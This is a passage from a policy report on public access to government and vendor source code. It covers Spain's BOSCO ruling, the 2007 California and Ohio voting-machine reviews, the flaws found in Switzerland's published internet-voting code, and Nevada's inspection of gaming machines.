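The Supreme Court's main objection to the security argument was that it was too general. The Court could not reopen the lower courts' finding that disclosure carried a risk, because appeals at that level do not cover questions of fact. But the transparency law requires a court to weigh the risk against the public interest in access, and the Audiencia Nacional had not done so. The Court reasoned that if a risk common to all software were enough to justify refusal, nobody could ever obtain source code from the state. It added that officials can usually foresee such risks and design the program to withstand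 them. The code also contained no personal data.

The Court agreed with the government that copyright protects BOSCO, which Civio had conceded by the time of the hearing. But copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their costs, and that purpose carries less weight when a public body has written a program for its own official duties and has no market to sell it in. The Court suggested that conditions on access, such as a ban on passing on the code or a signed promise to keep it confidential, could deal with any remaining risk of misuse.

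It also argued that disclosure can improve security, because officials who expect outsiders to read their code have a reason to take more care with it, and independent readers may find vulnerabilities early enough for someone to fix them. Spain had already published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app, despite the sensitivity of the information involved.

The Court said only that openness might make BOSCO safer. It raised this possibility "in equally hypothetical terms" to the danger, according to the translation published by Civio. Evidence from elsewhere supports both sides. Heartbleed went unnoticed in public code, but outsiders found serious flaws in Switzerland's published voting code within weeks. The Court's suggestions also conflict. If only Civio may read the code, under a duty of confidentiality, an attacker gains little, but the public loses most of the benefit of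 many independent readers.

A narrower disclosure might have avoided some of this. As a fallback, Civio asked for only the part of the code that decides who qualifies. An attacker would probably care more about the parts that handle log-ins and database connections. The lower courts rejected the request because Civio made it too late in the proceedings. The government maintained that its objections covered the whole program.

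Civio's case was stronger because BOSCO made decisions automatically, without giving reasons, and the people affected were poor. In November 2024, Spain's data protection agency had classed the program's results as automated decisions. The Court also noted that no independent authority was checking that such programs worked properly. The Transparency Council had changed its mind about access to algorithms and withdrew from defending its own 2019 decision.

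The ruling seems narrower than Civio's reading, in which it now applies to every program that public administrations use and that affects citizens. The Court said that transparency may sometimes require access to source code, and it weighed the interests in this case. A private company that owns a program would have a stronger copyright claim than the ministry did. An agency with a fraud score like CNAF's could argue that disclosure would hamper its inspections. The Court rejected an exception on that ground for BOSCO because the lower court had given no reasons for applying it.

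The judgment does not bind courts in other countries, either. *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, an analysis by the Free Software Foundation Europe, contrasts the Spanish judgment with a Dutch case in which a volunteer failed to obtain the code of an app for watching parliamentary debates.

### After the judgment

Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* presents the ruling as a chance to read the complete code and look for further errors. As of early December 2026, almost fifteen months after the ruling, there appears to be no public report that the ministry has handed over the code or that anyone has found a new fault by reading it. This does not show that the ministry has refused to comply. The known faults in BOSCO were all found without access to the code.

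Civio has meanwhile turned to other programs. It has a 25,000-euro grant to map where public bodies are failing to comply with the precedent, according to *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026), a notice from the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports lawsuits over digital rights. Civio is preparing new requests, with algorithms in social security and public employment services among its priorities, and plans to pick two or three cases that it could take to court.

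## United States: voting machine code opened to state reviewers

In 2007 California got three private companies to hand over the code of their voting machines within a few months, whereas Civio spent seven years winning the right to see code that a ministry owned. California had more leverage than a transparency law provides, because its counties may not use a voting system without the state's approval, which the state could withdraw.

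### Certification and escrow before 2007

After the disputed presidential election of 2000, Congress gave the states money to replace punch cards and lever machines. Many counties bought touchscreen machines, which record votes electronically, or optical scanners, which read paper ballots. Most states relied on a private laboratory, called an Independent Testing Authority, to check each system against federal standards. The manufacturer chose and paid the laboratory, as gambling machine makers often do. One laboratory report, CIBER's *Diebold Election Systems, Inc. Source Code Review and Functional Testing* (2006), names Diebold as the client and treats the contents as Diebold's proprietary information.

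The laboratories read source code mainly to check it against a fixed list of requirements, and they could miss whole components. California asked three computer scientists to examine part of Diebold's software after someone demonstrated an attack on it. According to *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuBasic Interpreter* (Wagner, Jefferson and Bishop, 2006), the laboratories had never thoroughly tested that part.

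Some states also required manufacturers to place their code in escrow. Under New York's law (New York State Senate, *Escrow requirements*), a manufacturer must deposit a complete copy of its code with the state elections board, which keeps it confidential. Officials seldom had a reason to open such deposits.

*Analysis of an Electronic Voting System* (Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues, 2004) examined the leaked code mentioned earlier, which was Diebold's, and showed that an ordinary voter could cast unlimited votes without the machine detecting it. Laboratories had nevertheless certified Diebold's machines.

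### How California got the code

Debra Bowen became California's Secretary of State, the official who runs its elections, in January 2007 and announced a "top-to-bottom review" of the state's voting systems. The state's Elections Code required her to review the systems periodically and allowed her to withdraw approval from any she found defective or otherwise unacceptable. Earlier approvals also carried conditions. The California Secretary of State's *Conditional Approval of Election Systems and Software Inka Vote Plus* describes one that required the manufacturer to supply a working system and its source code on request, and to pay the reasonable cost of reviewing the code.

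The University of California ran the review under contract. It covered systems made by Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia, and involved 42 researchers from around the country. Source code teams read the programs, while red teams attacked the machines as an intruder would. Documentation teams studied manuals and the laboratories' reports, and accessibility reviewers tested whether people with disabilities could vote. Work ran from 31 May to 20 July, because the law required Bowen to decide by 3 August, six months before the presidential primary.

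The Sequoia code reviewers worked in a locked, alarmed room at Berkeley, on computers with no outside connection, and destroyed the company's material when they finished. These terms were about as strict as those of the Delaware court described earlier, but the Sequoia reviewers were free to publish their findings. They did so in full, putting only details such as file names and line numbers in a confidential annex.

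The reviewers could not read all of Sequoia's code. The system had more than 800,000 lines, and a trained engineer can inspect roughly 100 lines an hour, according to Blaze, Cordero and colleagues (2007), in *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System*. Reading it all would have taken about 8,000 hours, but eight people working forty-hour weeks for the six weeks they had the code could put in only about 1,900 hours. The reviewers therefore picked the parts where a flaw would matter most, and once they had strong evidence that a protection failed, they moved on to the next.

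Blaze and colleagues thought this method was particularly unlikely to expose a well-hidden back door, and they noted that a manual review that found half of all defects would be doing very well by industry standards. They also did no build matching. They never received the full set of tools for compiling the code, so they could not tell whether the code they reviewed was the code running in Californian polling places.

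### What the reviewers found

All three systems had serious weaknesses, many of them elementary. *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*, a slide presentation by Wagner, who led the source code teams, gives examples. Sequoia had invented its own method of encrypting passwords, which turned "sekret" into "sekretXYZ" (Wagner substituted "XYZ" for the actual letters). One of Diebold's passwords was "diebold". Hart had left out encryption in some places.

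Sequoia had also written its secret keys permanently into the software, apparently using the same keys in every machine it sold. Anyone who obtained one machine, in any state, could extract the keys that protected elections in every California county using the system.

The machines in all three systems also accepted data from other machines without checking it, which allowed a virus to spread. Someone with brief access to a single voting machine or memory card could plant malicious code on it. When officials connected that machine or card to the county's central computer after the election, the code could take over the computer, which would then infect every voting machine it prepared for the next election.

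Some faults could reveal how people voted without affecting the count. Diebold's touchscreen machine stored votes in the order people cast them, with the time of each, so an official who knew the order in which people voted could work out each person's vote. Hart's machine shuffled its records, but its log contained enough information to restore the original order.

Blaze (2007), in *California voting systems code review now released*, was struck by the "utter banality" of most of the flaws and could not explain how the systems had passed certification. He thought deliberate back doors would be mostly unnecessary in software this easy to subvert.

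Many of these faults count as surfaced problems, since the laboratories had previously had a chance to find them. But some were already known. A study for Alameda County had reported aspects of Sequoia's weaknesses in 2006, and others had published flaws in Diebold's machines.

It is harder to say how much the code reviewers added to the red teams' findings. The red teams got past the physical and software protections of every system, and their reports, published a week earlier, were alarming on their own. On Sequoia, the two groups also worked closely together, so their contributions can't be cleanly separated. The code reviews mainly showed why the attacks worked and how far they could reach. A successful break-in might reveal one flaw, but the code reviewers found that Sequoia had no reliable protection on any of its mechanisms for transmitting results or updating software.

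### Conditions instead of repairs

On 3 August, minutes before the deadline, Bowen withdrew approval from all three systems and reapproved them with conditions. EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, listed the main ones for Diebold and Sequoia:

- Each polling place could have only one touchscreen machine, for voters with disabilities.
- Officials had to count by hand the paper record of every vote cast on those machines, and to check more ballots in close contests, at the manufacturer's expense.
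- Before the primary, counties had to reinstall all software from certified copies held by the federal laboratories.
- Officials had to reset default passwords and keys before each election.

Hart's system faced similar security rules but no limit on the number of machines, and lighter audits.

Reinstalling the software partly made up for the lack of build matching, since it ensured that machines ran the certified program, though not that this program was built from the code the researchers had read. The state took another safeguard directly from the Diebold code reviewers, who had proposed that counties stop viruses from spreading by reading returning memory cards only on a separate computer and wiping that computer after every election. California Secretary of State (2007) later included this "air gap" in its conditions for ES&S optical scanners, which the Diebold team had not reviewed.

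None of this corrected the code. The Diebold reviewers thought patching individual flaws was unlikely to make the system secure, because the design kept producing new ones, and Blaze said all three products needed re-engineering "from the ground up". A state official can impose a hand count in an afternoon, but a manufacturer may need years to redesign a voting system, which counties must then buy.

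### InkaVote and the copy in escrow

In March Bowen gave a fourth manufacturer, Election Systems & Software (ES&S), thirty days to deliver its InkaVote Plus system and the system's code. ES&S missed that deadline and another in May. Los Angeles County used the machine to warn voters who had left a ballot blank or marked too many candidates, and to print ballots for people who voted by listening to a recording.

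On 21 June Bowen announced that she would seek the copy of ES&S's source code held in escrow, a step that the California Secretary of State's *Secretary of State Debra Bowen Moves To Tap ES&S's Escrowed Source Code* (2007) called "unprecedented". ES&S agreed to take part in the review four days later and delivered the last items the next day. By then half the review period had passed, and too little time remained to test the system.

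The software in escrow may not have been the version the state had certified. Bowen's deputy, Lowell Finley, told a Los Angeles newspaper that the version numbers differed, as quoted by Scoop, a New Zealand news site. Bowen confirmed in late July that the question was still open, in an exchange Friedman transcribed in *California Finds DRE Touch-Screen Voting Systems Easily Hackable*, a post on a campaigning blog. She does not appear to have published an explanation later. The mismatch may have been a clerical error, but it shows that if nobody checks an escrow deposit when it arrives, a wrong one can go unnoticed until it is needed.

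That summer, paperwork from ES&S and its customers was enough to show another mismatch. The company had sold five counties 972 ballot-marking machines of a version California had never certified, according to a statement by Bowen that Friedman reproduced in *ES&S to Face Millions in Fines, Possible Decertification in CA*.

Bowen withdrew approval of InkaVote Plus on 3 August because ES&S had obstructed the review. The county's election chief called the machine essential for meeting federal requirements, and the state arranged a late review. atsec's *InkaVote Plus Source Code Review* (2007) describes the twelve days two reviewers spent on it in October. They used the testing laboratory's copy of the code, verified by digital fingerprints, instead of the one in escrow. They found a weak home-made cipher protecting the master key, and 106 places where the program built database commands with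 no apparent check on the data going into them. They saw no deliberate back door, but said several flaws could serve as one.

A red team then forged an election disc that the machine accepted as genuine, and the disc switched off the machine's warning about ballots with too many marks. Accessibility experts found a different kind of fault by watching people use the machine. If a voter using the audio ballot chose a candidate and then tried to write in another name, the machine seemed to accept the new name but printed the earlier choice on the ballot.

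On 2 January 2008 Bowen approved InkaVote Plus again, but only for Los Angeles's limited uses of it. The withdrawal of approval applied from the February primary onwards, so ES&S's delay does not seem to have kept the machine out of any election. Before the August decisions, Schneier had warned in *More on the California Voting Machine Review* that vendors would refuse to cooperate more often if refusing carried no penalty. Bowen imposed a penalty, but she could not easily keep it in place when the state's largest county depended on the machine.

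### Ohio repeats the test

Ohio ran a similar study, called EVEREST, in late 2007. It cost $1.9 million in federal money, according to the state's announcement, reposted in Daily Kos' *From The Ohio Secretary State Jennifer Brunner's Office* (2007). University teams examined systems by ES&S, Hart and Premier (Diebold's new name), this time with access to both the code and the machines.

Ohio also hired MicroSolved, a commercial security firm, to attack the ES&S system without its source code, which came close to a direct test of what access to the code adds. *Security Evaluation of ES&S Voting Machines and Election Management System* (Aviv, Cerný and colleagues) reports that MicroSolved did well against the ordinary Windows computers and the machines' physical defences. It could reach the voting machines' unprotected ports but could not manipulate the data passing through them, so it could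 not show that many of the attacks it had imagined would work. It also missed the most serious problem, which was that an infected voting machine could take over the county's central system and, through it, every other machine.

The academic team, which had the code, found that problem. It also found a type of electronic key that let the holder skip the machine's passwords, a feature missing from all the manuals the team received. The commercial firms reported a few problems that the academics had missed.

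The comparison does not isolate the effect of access to the code, because the two groups also had different skills and resources. Aviv and colleagues, who were judging their own work, mostly credit their success to thinking like attackers and going straight for likely weak points, whereas the firms followed a standard procedure. Still, access to the code is the most natural explanation for why one group understood how the machines communicated and the other did not.

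EVEREST also covered two manufacturers, Hart and Premier, whose systems California had just reviewed. *Systemic Issues in the Hart InterCivic and Premier Voting Systems*, by Butler, Enck and colleagues, reports that in nine weeks the team assigned to them found 27 new issues in Hart's system and doubled the number of publicly known weaknesses in Premier's. The team was finding flaws faster at the end than at the beginning. Some of the new flaws were in equipment that nobody had examined before, but California's reviewers had clearly left many undiscovered, as they had warned.

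The second team never received the confidential annexes on Hart's system, and saw some of the annexes on Premier's only in the last days of the study. Its members therefore spent many hours searching for lines of code that earlier reviewers had already located. They recommended that future reviewers get all such annexes at the start, under a confidentiality agreement.

### "Unrealistic" tests

Manufacturers and election officials objected that the researchers had attacked machines in a laboratory, without the protections of a real election, in which poll workers watch the machines, counties seal them and lock them up, and officials test them beforehand. They were right about the method. *Overview of Red Team Reports* (Bishop, 2007) says that California's red teams worked "without making assumptions about compensating controls". The Sequoia code reviewers did not study county procedures either,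 and said that the practical danger depended heavily on them. In Ohio, all three manufacturers disputed the findings, according to *'Critical' flaws in voting systems worry Ohio* (2007).

Blaze replied that the red teams had succeeded because the machines' own security did not work, and that the code proved this. Elections would then depend entirely on procedures for protection, but the people who designed the locks and seals seem to have assumed that the software was sound. On InkaVote Plus, testers removed the seals with household chemicals and simple tools, then put them back without leaving a trace. If a virus can spread through a county, carelessness at one polling place is enough to put the whole county at risk.

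The officials had a point about how likely an attack was. The studies showed that someone could alter an election, not that anyone had. But the code reviews also exposed the failure of laboratories that had certified software with these flaws, which good procedures in the counties do not explain.

### What changed afterwards

Some flaws remained or came back. Researchers reported in 2006 that a Diebold touchscreen machine would install new software from any memory card without checking where it came from. In Ohio, Butler and colleagues found the same mistake in Premier's newer electronic poll book, which replaces the printed list of voters. They also found a way for a voter to cast unlimited votes on a Premier machine, more than three years after Kohno and colleagues described the same danger in Diebold's leaked code.

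California made outside code review a regular part of its own approvals. For example, atsec (2016) examined a later version of the ES&S system that Ohio had tested. The federal Election Assistance Commission took over accrediting laboratories, but manufacturers still choose and pay the laboratories. Wyle's *Democracy Suite 4.0 Source Code Review Report*, which assessed the code under the 2005 federal guidelines, covered qualities such as readability and modularity as well as security.

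The commission's next major revision, the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines 2.0 of February 2021, took a different approach by requiring "software independence", an idea that Ronald Rivest and John Wack proposed in 2006. A voting system has this property if a software fault that nobody notices can never alter the result without leaving some way to detect the alteration. The software may still be wrong, but there must be separate evidence that would reveal a wrong result. This evidence is usually paper ballots. The guidelines are voluntary, and states can keep using machines certified under older versions.

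Paper ballots help only if someone checks them. David Jefferson, who had co-written the 2006 study of Diebold's software, called auditing "the most powerful tool we have" in a comment on Friedman's post in July 2007. Many experts now favour the risk-limiting audit, in which officials draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand until the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If it never does, they count all the ballots by hand. The risk limit is the greatest chance that the audit will let a wrong outcome stand.

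Mark Lindeman, Philip Stark and Vincent Yates published a simple version in 2012. Suppose the machines report that one of two candidates won by 55 per cent to 45. The auditors start with the number 1. They multiply it by 1.1 (0.55 divided by 0.5) for each sampled ballot that favours the reported winner, and by 0.9 (0.45 divided by 0.5) for each that favours the reported loser. With a risk limit of 5 per cent, they stop when the number reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 0.05. If the reported winner actually tied or lost, the number has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20.

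When the machines are right, this audit needs about 600 ballots on average, whether the state has a hundred thousand voters or ten million. That number grows quickly as the margin shrinks, reaching about 15,000 at 51 per cent to 49.

Such an audit can reveal a wrong count whatever the cause, because a virus, a programming error and a mislaid box of ballots all create a difference between the paper ballots and the reported result. When Georgia counted about five million presidential ballots by hand in 2020, it confirmed the winner and found several thousand votes that counties had missed, including some on memory cards that nobody had uploaded. Reading the source code would not have found those votes. An audit also doesn't need the manufacturer's cooperation, and it checks the result of the actual election, whereas the code that reviewers read may not be the code that ran on the machines.

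A paper audit depends on the paper record being correct. Aviv and colleagues pointed out that malicious software in the ES&S touchscreen machine could print misleading choices, or cancel a printed vote after the voter had left. This is one reason many experts prefer ballots that voters mark by hand. An audit also would not have revealed that Diebold's machines recorded the order of votes, since every total would have been correct. The Los Angeles ballots with missing write-in names would have passed any paper audit, because the machine had printed the wrong vote.

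## Switzerland: internet voting code published by law

Many American experts favour audits that need paper ballots, but internet voting produces none. Swiss law therefore requires internet voting systems to produce mathematical evidence that the count is right, and requires cantons to publish the code that produces this evidence. Swiss Post, the national postal company, published its code on 7 February 2019. Less than five weeks later, cryptographers showed that the system could produce valid-looking evidence for a false result.

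### The duty to publish

Swiss cantons have run trials of internet voting since 2004, but the Federal Chancellery sets the security rules and must authorise each use in a federal vote. For years outsiders saw little of the code. Driza Maurer (2018), in *E-voting source code publication*, describes how a Geneva voter asked for the code of the canton's system, and the federal supreme court held in 2006 that reading a printed copy at the canton's offices was sufficient access. Geneva first published part of its code ten years later. After several members of parliament called for more openness, the Chancellery made publication compulsory from July 2018.

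The duty applied to systems with "complete verifiability", meaning that voters can confirm that the servers recorded their choice and auditors can confirm that the servers counted the recorded votes correctly. A canton needed such a system to offer internet voting to its whole electorate. Swiss Post was seeking approval for sVote 2.1, developed by the Spanish company Scytl, as a system of this kind. It did not have to publish the source code of an older version, which four cantons had used since 2016, because that version let voters check their own votes but did not let auditors check the count.

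The code was published after it had been certified, and outsiders were to have time to study it before anyone voted with it. The case is unusually useful as evidence because the certifiers had already had a chance to catch anything that outsiders found.

### Swiss Post's terms

The ordinance let anyone examine, modify and run the code and publish studies of it. Swiss Post nevertheless made readers register and accept Scytl and Swiss Post's *Electronic Voting Solution Source Code Access Agreement*. Only individuals acting on their own account could register, which excluded universities and anyone examining the code as an employee. Readers could not share the code, and they had to report flaws confidentially. They then had to wait at least 45 days after their last exchange with the companies before publishing, and the companies could set a longer period. With the next national vote on 19 May,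 someone who reported a flaw on 12 March could not have published it before 26 April, or later still if they exchanged further messages with the companies.

Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague, who found the best-known flaw, never registered. They downloaded a copy that someone had posted elsewhere, and researchers with official access confirmed it was genuine. Scytl had said it could not guarantee that such copies were authentic and would respond only to comments sent through the official channel. The three then agreed with the Chancellery and Swiss Post on how to make their findings public.

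The law therefore put the code into circulation, but Swiss Post's terms might have kept the flaw secret for weeks. When the Swiss Federal Chancellery announced the discovery on 12 March, it told Swiss Post to review the terms as well as its security processes, according to its *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019).

### How a server could fake the shuffle proof

Four servers take turns shuffling the encrypted votes, because decrypting them in the order they arrived would let someone match each vote to a voter. Each server also re-encrypts every vote so that nobody can follow it through the shuffle by its appearance.

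This also hides cheating, because a dishonest server could insert votes of its own. Each server must therefore supply a zero-knowledge proof that the votes it passed on are the ones it received, without revealing their new order. The server first makes a cryptographic commitment to that order, like putting it in a sealed envelope, and then learns the random numbers that its proof must satisfy. The proof is convincing only if the server cannot change the order after committing to it.

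A simplified version shows how sVote's seal worked and how it failed. All results here are remainders after division by 23. To seal a number *a*, the server picks a random number *r* and publishes 2^*r* × 8^*a*.

| Number sealed (*a*) | Random number (*r*) | Calculation | Published seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 2⁵ × 8⁴ gives 9 × 2 | 18 |
| 6 | 10 | 2¹⁰ × 8⁶ gives 12 × 13 = 156 | 18 |

A server that sealed a 4 can later present it as a 6, because the published 18 fits both. It can do this because it has the exponent, 3, that turns 2 into 8. Raising the sealed number by 2 multiplies the result by 8², or 2⁶, so the server lowers *r* by 6 to compensate. This takes *r* from 5 to −1, which is equivalent to 10 because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps.

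The exponent 3 is the trapdoor. Anyone can find it in the toy version, but sVote's numbers had more than 600 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to recover an exponent from numbers that large. However, sVote's code created its numbers by picking random exponents and computing the powers, so the server had held those exponents in memory. Security depended on the server erasing them, and the auditors had no way to check that it did.

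Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019), in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, illustrate the attack with an election in which candidate A gets two votes, B gets one and a third candidate gets one. The dishonest server replaces one of A's votes with a copy of B's, so B wins, and the proof still passes verification. The researchers published example proofs so that others could run the check.

In this version of the attack, the server also needs the random numbers that voters' devices used to encrypt the votes it handles dishonestly. It could get them through malicious software on those devices or by exploiting a weak random number generator. Another version works without these numbers, but only if the candidates are numbered in certain ways and the ballot allows several choices.

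Swiss Post stressed in *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* that an attacker would have needed control of its secured computers and help from several insiders. That is true, but the proof was meant to catch insiders, and the ordinance required it to work even if only one of the server-side components was trustworthy.

In principle, a simple repair is for the system to derive its numbers by a public procedure, for example one that starts from the name of the election, so that nobody chooses the exponents. Auditors then repeat the procedure to check the numbers. Swiss Post and Scytl adopted a standard method of this kind.

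### Two further flaws

The second flaw was in how the servers prove, after the shuffle, that they decrypted the votes correctly. In this kind of proof, the server computes its own random challenge by applying a hash, a function that turns any input into an unpredictable number, to the statement it is about to prove. If the hash leaves out the statement, the server can compute the challenge first and then choose a statement to fit it.

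sVote made this mistake by leaving part of the encrypted vote out of the hash. Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019), in *How not to prove your election outcome*, showed that a dishonest server could compute the challenge first and pick the encrypted vote afterwards. It could then turn votes for a candidate it opposed into nonsense and "prove" that it had decrypted them correctly. Election officials would probably notice the invalid votes, but the formal check would pass, and finding the culprit might mean breaking the secrecy of some ballots.

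Scytl's specification and code used the weaker version of this proof, although its mathematical security report described a sound one. Comparing the code with the specification, as in the Spanish case, would not have exposed the error. Finding it required comparing the specification with the security report, or understanding why the missing part mattered.

The third flaw was the same mistake in the software on the voter's device, and it also affected the older system. Swiss voters receive a sheet by post with a secret code for each possible choice. After voting, they check that the code on the screen matches the one on paper. According to *Addendum to How not to prove your election outcome* by Lewis, Pereira and Teague, malicious software could submit a nonsense vote with a false proof that it matched the voter's choice. The server would return the expected code, so the voter would be satisfied,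 but her vote would be invalid when the servers decrypted it.

On 12 March the Chancellery said that the older system was unaffected, which was correct for the shuffle flaw. By the end of the month Swiss Post had confirmed that the older system, which Thurgau, Neuchâtel, Fribourg and Basel-Stadt had used since 2016, had another flaw. Swiss Post ruled out past manipulation because the attack would have left invalid votes, which decryption would have exposed. The law had not required publication of the older system's code, so the public learned of the flaw only because the published version had it too.

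*How not to prove your election outcome*, a longer paper by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, described another attack that would have left no invalid votes. If someone had chosen sVote's numerical settings dishonestly, one server working with malicious software on the voter's device could have swapped one valid vote for another and still returned the code the voter expected.

### What hackers and certifiers missed

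Swiss Post also invited hackers to attack the system from 25 February to 24 March. Its *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019) gives separate results for this intrusion test and for the first seven weeks of public code review.

| | Intrusion test | Published source code |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 173 | 84 |
| Accepted | 16 | 28 |
| Critical | 0 | 3 |

About 3,200 people from 137 countries registered for the test, but far fewer seriously tried to break in. According to PortSwigger's *Researchers discovered 16 ‘minor’ vulnerabilities in controversial online voting system*, only 822 asked for the sample voting cards, and 80 people submitted all 173 reports. The top reward, for manipulating votes without detection, was 50,000 francs. iTnews' *Swiss government invites public to find holes in e-voting system* reported that flaws in the source code didn't qualify for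 rewards. Readers had to submit those separately, so anyone who showed from the code how a server could alter votes undetected earned nothing under the test's rules.

The table is a little unfair to the hackers, because they attacked from outside and the rules barred them from targeting the cantons or the printers of the code sheets. Tricking staff earned no reward. Exploiting the critical flaws required an insider or a compromised device. Even so, a longer test of the same kind would probably not have found the shuffle flaw. In an honest election, a system with the trapdoor gives correct results and valid proofs, so someone who only watches it run would see nothing wrong.

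The certifiers are harder to excuse. Haines and colleagues learned afterwards that sVote already contained a correct routine for generating the numbers, but the shuffle program did not use it. As far as they knew, none of the official auditors had noticed. Scytl also had a formal proof that the whole system was secure, but the proof assumed that the shuffle was sound.

The Swiss Federal Chancellery acknowledged in its *Partial revision of the Ordinance on Political Rights* (2022) that disclosure and the independent review that followed revealed significant flaws that earlier evaluations and certifications had not detected. The admission is credible because the Chancellery had designed the evaluation and certification requirements itself.

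Under the old rules, the cantons or the system's operator hired the certifiers. This resembles the American arrangement, in which manufacturers choose their own laboratories, and it may have made the certifiers less demanding. A lack of expertise seems at least as good an explanation for why they missed the shuffle flaw. Thomas Haines in Norway and Rolf Haenni in Bern each found it independently of Lewis, Pereira and Teague. Three separate discoveries within weeks suggest that a specialist in election cryptography who read that part of the code was quite likely to see the problem. Publication brought in such specialists without anyone having to know whom to hire, whereas California's closed review depended on the experts the state had picked.

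Swiss Post said that the shuffle flaw had already been found in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. Scytl (2019) rejected this account, and Lewis (2019) thought that the two companies' statements contradicted each other and that neither gave a valid explanation. If Swiss Post was right, private review had found the flaw, but the follow-up failed. The flaw still counts as a surfaced problem, because it was still in certified code when outsiders made it public and would probably have stayed there otherwise. Neither company seems to have claimed that it already knew about the other two critical flaws.

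### New South Wales

The Australian state of New South Wales used Scytl's software in its internet voting system, iVote. During the 2015 state election, researchers found that an attacker could expose or replace votes. According to *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015), they could not warn officials before the election because the electoral commission had kept the code and detailed design secret.

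Four years later, the Swiss disclosure helped expose a flaw in New South Wales's iVote system. Scytl said in *Source code for 2019 NSW state election online voting released* that a finding from Switzerland led it to send the state a patch before the March 2019 election, in which more than 230,000 people used iVote. Haines and colleagues describe the election as already running when the flaw came to light, a difference that may arise because online voting opened before polling day. They argue that without the Swiss rules the flaw would probably have gone unnoticed throughout the election.

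Swiss law had exposed a fault in another country's election, where the code was still secret. The benefit was limited to what the two systems shared. The commission said the decryption flaw did not affect iVote, but outsiders could not check this at the time because New South Wales did not release its code until after the election. Haines and colleagues note that Scytl also claims customers in Canada, Brazil, Mexico, India and the United Kingdom, but they could not say whether the same errors were present there.

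### The suspension and the new rules

At first Swiss Post planned to include the corrected shuffle code in its next regular release. After the later findings, it withheld its system from the vote of 19 May 2019, and no version ran in that October's federal elections. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Review Swiss Post system with individual verifiability 2019* lists three reviews of the older system that the Chancellery commissioned. The government paid Teague and Pereira for one review and a group that included Haenni for another. These three researchers had earlier found the flaws without pay.

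In June 2019 the federal government also shelved a plan to make the internet a regular way to vote, partly because of problems with the systems. Geneva withdrew its own system at about the same time, leaving Switzerland with none. Swiss Post bought Scytl's system in 2020 and reworked it. New rules took effect in July 2022, and three cantons resumed online voting in June 2023.

The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Federal Chancellery Ordinance of 25 May 2022 on Electronic Voting* (2022) fixes several weaknesses of the 2019 arrangement. Cantons must ensure publication of the code, instructions for compiling and running it, and a list of known flaws. They must also publish evidence that the installed programs were built from the published code, which California's reviewers could not check. Common third-party software, such as operating systems and databases, is exempt.

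Readers no longer have to register, and they may publish the flaws they find. Whoever sets the terms of use can take legal action over a breach only if someone uses the code commercially or in a live system. The Chancellery, rather than the operator or the cantons, now commissions most of the examinations. The rules also cap internet voting at 30 per cent of a canton's voters and 10 per cent of voters nationally, which limits how many votes an undetected flaw can affect. Citizens abroad and some voters with disabilities don't count towards the caps.

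In the first check of Swiss Post's infrastructure and operations under the new regime, the examiners tested 73 criteria and recorded 24 failures to comply, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery. Researchers updating the formal proofs for the revised system also found an attack that could have revealed how everyone voted.

### Paying for flaws

The 2022 rules also require a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a genuine flaw. According to Swiss Post's *Publications and source code*, the company started its programme in 2021, when it published all the core components of the new system. Unlike the 2019 test, the programme covers faults in the code. In 2024 the company raised its rewards to as much as 50,000 francs for a critical flaw and 250,000 for manipulating votes undetected, according to Swiss Post's *The key facts about the 2024 e-voting hacker test*.

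Payments have been far smaller. The 2022 intrusion test produced one confirmed finding, of low severity. The 2024 test also produced one, for which Swiss Post paid 4,500 francs, including a bonus for being first. Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 30 September 2025* (2025) reports another 4,500 euros in rewards since the previous update. The issues it lists include a missing configuration-file check that Swiss Post considered highly unlikely to be exploitable.

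*Hacker test passed* (Dauner, 2026), a post by a Swiss Post spokesman, reports that the July 2026 test drew 85 submissions, of which the company confirmed six, and led to about 38,000 francs in rewards. The most serious finding, rated "high", could have affected the availability of the voting server but not the security of votes already cast. Participants connected from 5,479 internet addresses, about twice as many as in 2025, and Swiss Post gave 20 selected testers extra means of examining the system.

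These results are more reassuring than a clean certificate would be, because the code is open, the rewards are substantial and outsiders may publish what they find. But a large number of visitors is weak evidence that they would have caught a serious fault. In 2019 thousands of registered hackers missed faults that a handful of cryptographers found, and Haines and colleagues had read only a small fraction of the code. A bounty also pays only for success, so it cannot guarantee that anyone capable will spend weeks on a difficult part.

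Commissioned examinations help to fill that gap. Independent examinations were among the main items in the one-off costs of about 1.25 million francs that the federal government budgeted for 2021 and 2022. The cantons expected to spend a similar amount on the first stage of reforms. Haenni is now one of the regular examiners. *Examination of the Swiss Post Internet Voting System* (Haenni, Koenig and Locher, 2026), his latest review, covers five releases between June and December 2025, the last four about a month apart.

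## Gambling machines and lottery draws: code inspected before use

Nevada casinos may not offer a slot machine to the public until the state has approved it. Before approval, a laboratory reads the source code, compiles it, and checks that the result is the program casinos will run. Until 2022, Swiss law did not require public evidence that internet voting systems ran the program compiled from their source code. But gamblers, unlike Swiss voters, cannot read the code, and they rarely learn what the inspectors found.

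### From submission to approval

The Nevada Gaming Control Board reviews machines under rules made by the Nevada Gaming Commission. Until 2012 the board's own staff did the testing, which was already unusual, according to an article on the testing laboratory BMM's website. The governor supported switching to private laboratories to encourage new games. The law firm Lewis Roca's *Nevada Gaming Control Board Issues Gaming Technology Approval Guidelines* reports that since July 2024 the board has relied on the laboratories' results "to the fullest extent possible".

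The manufacturer pays the laboratory a negotiated fee, much as in American voting machine certification. The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026) includes rules meant to limit this conflict of interest. A laboratory may not own a stake in a manufacturer or help design machines. It must let the board enter its premises at any time and must report any improper attempt to influence its results. For their first year, employees who came from a manufacturer may not test products they worked on there.

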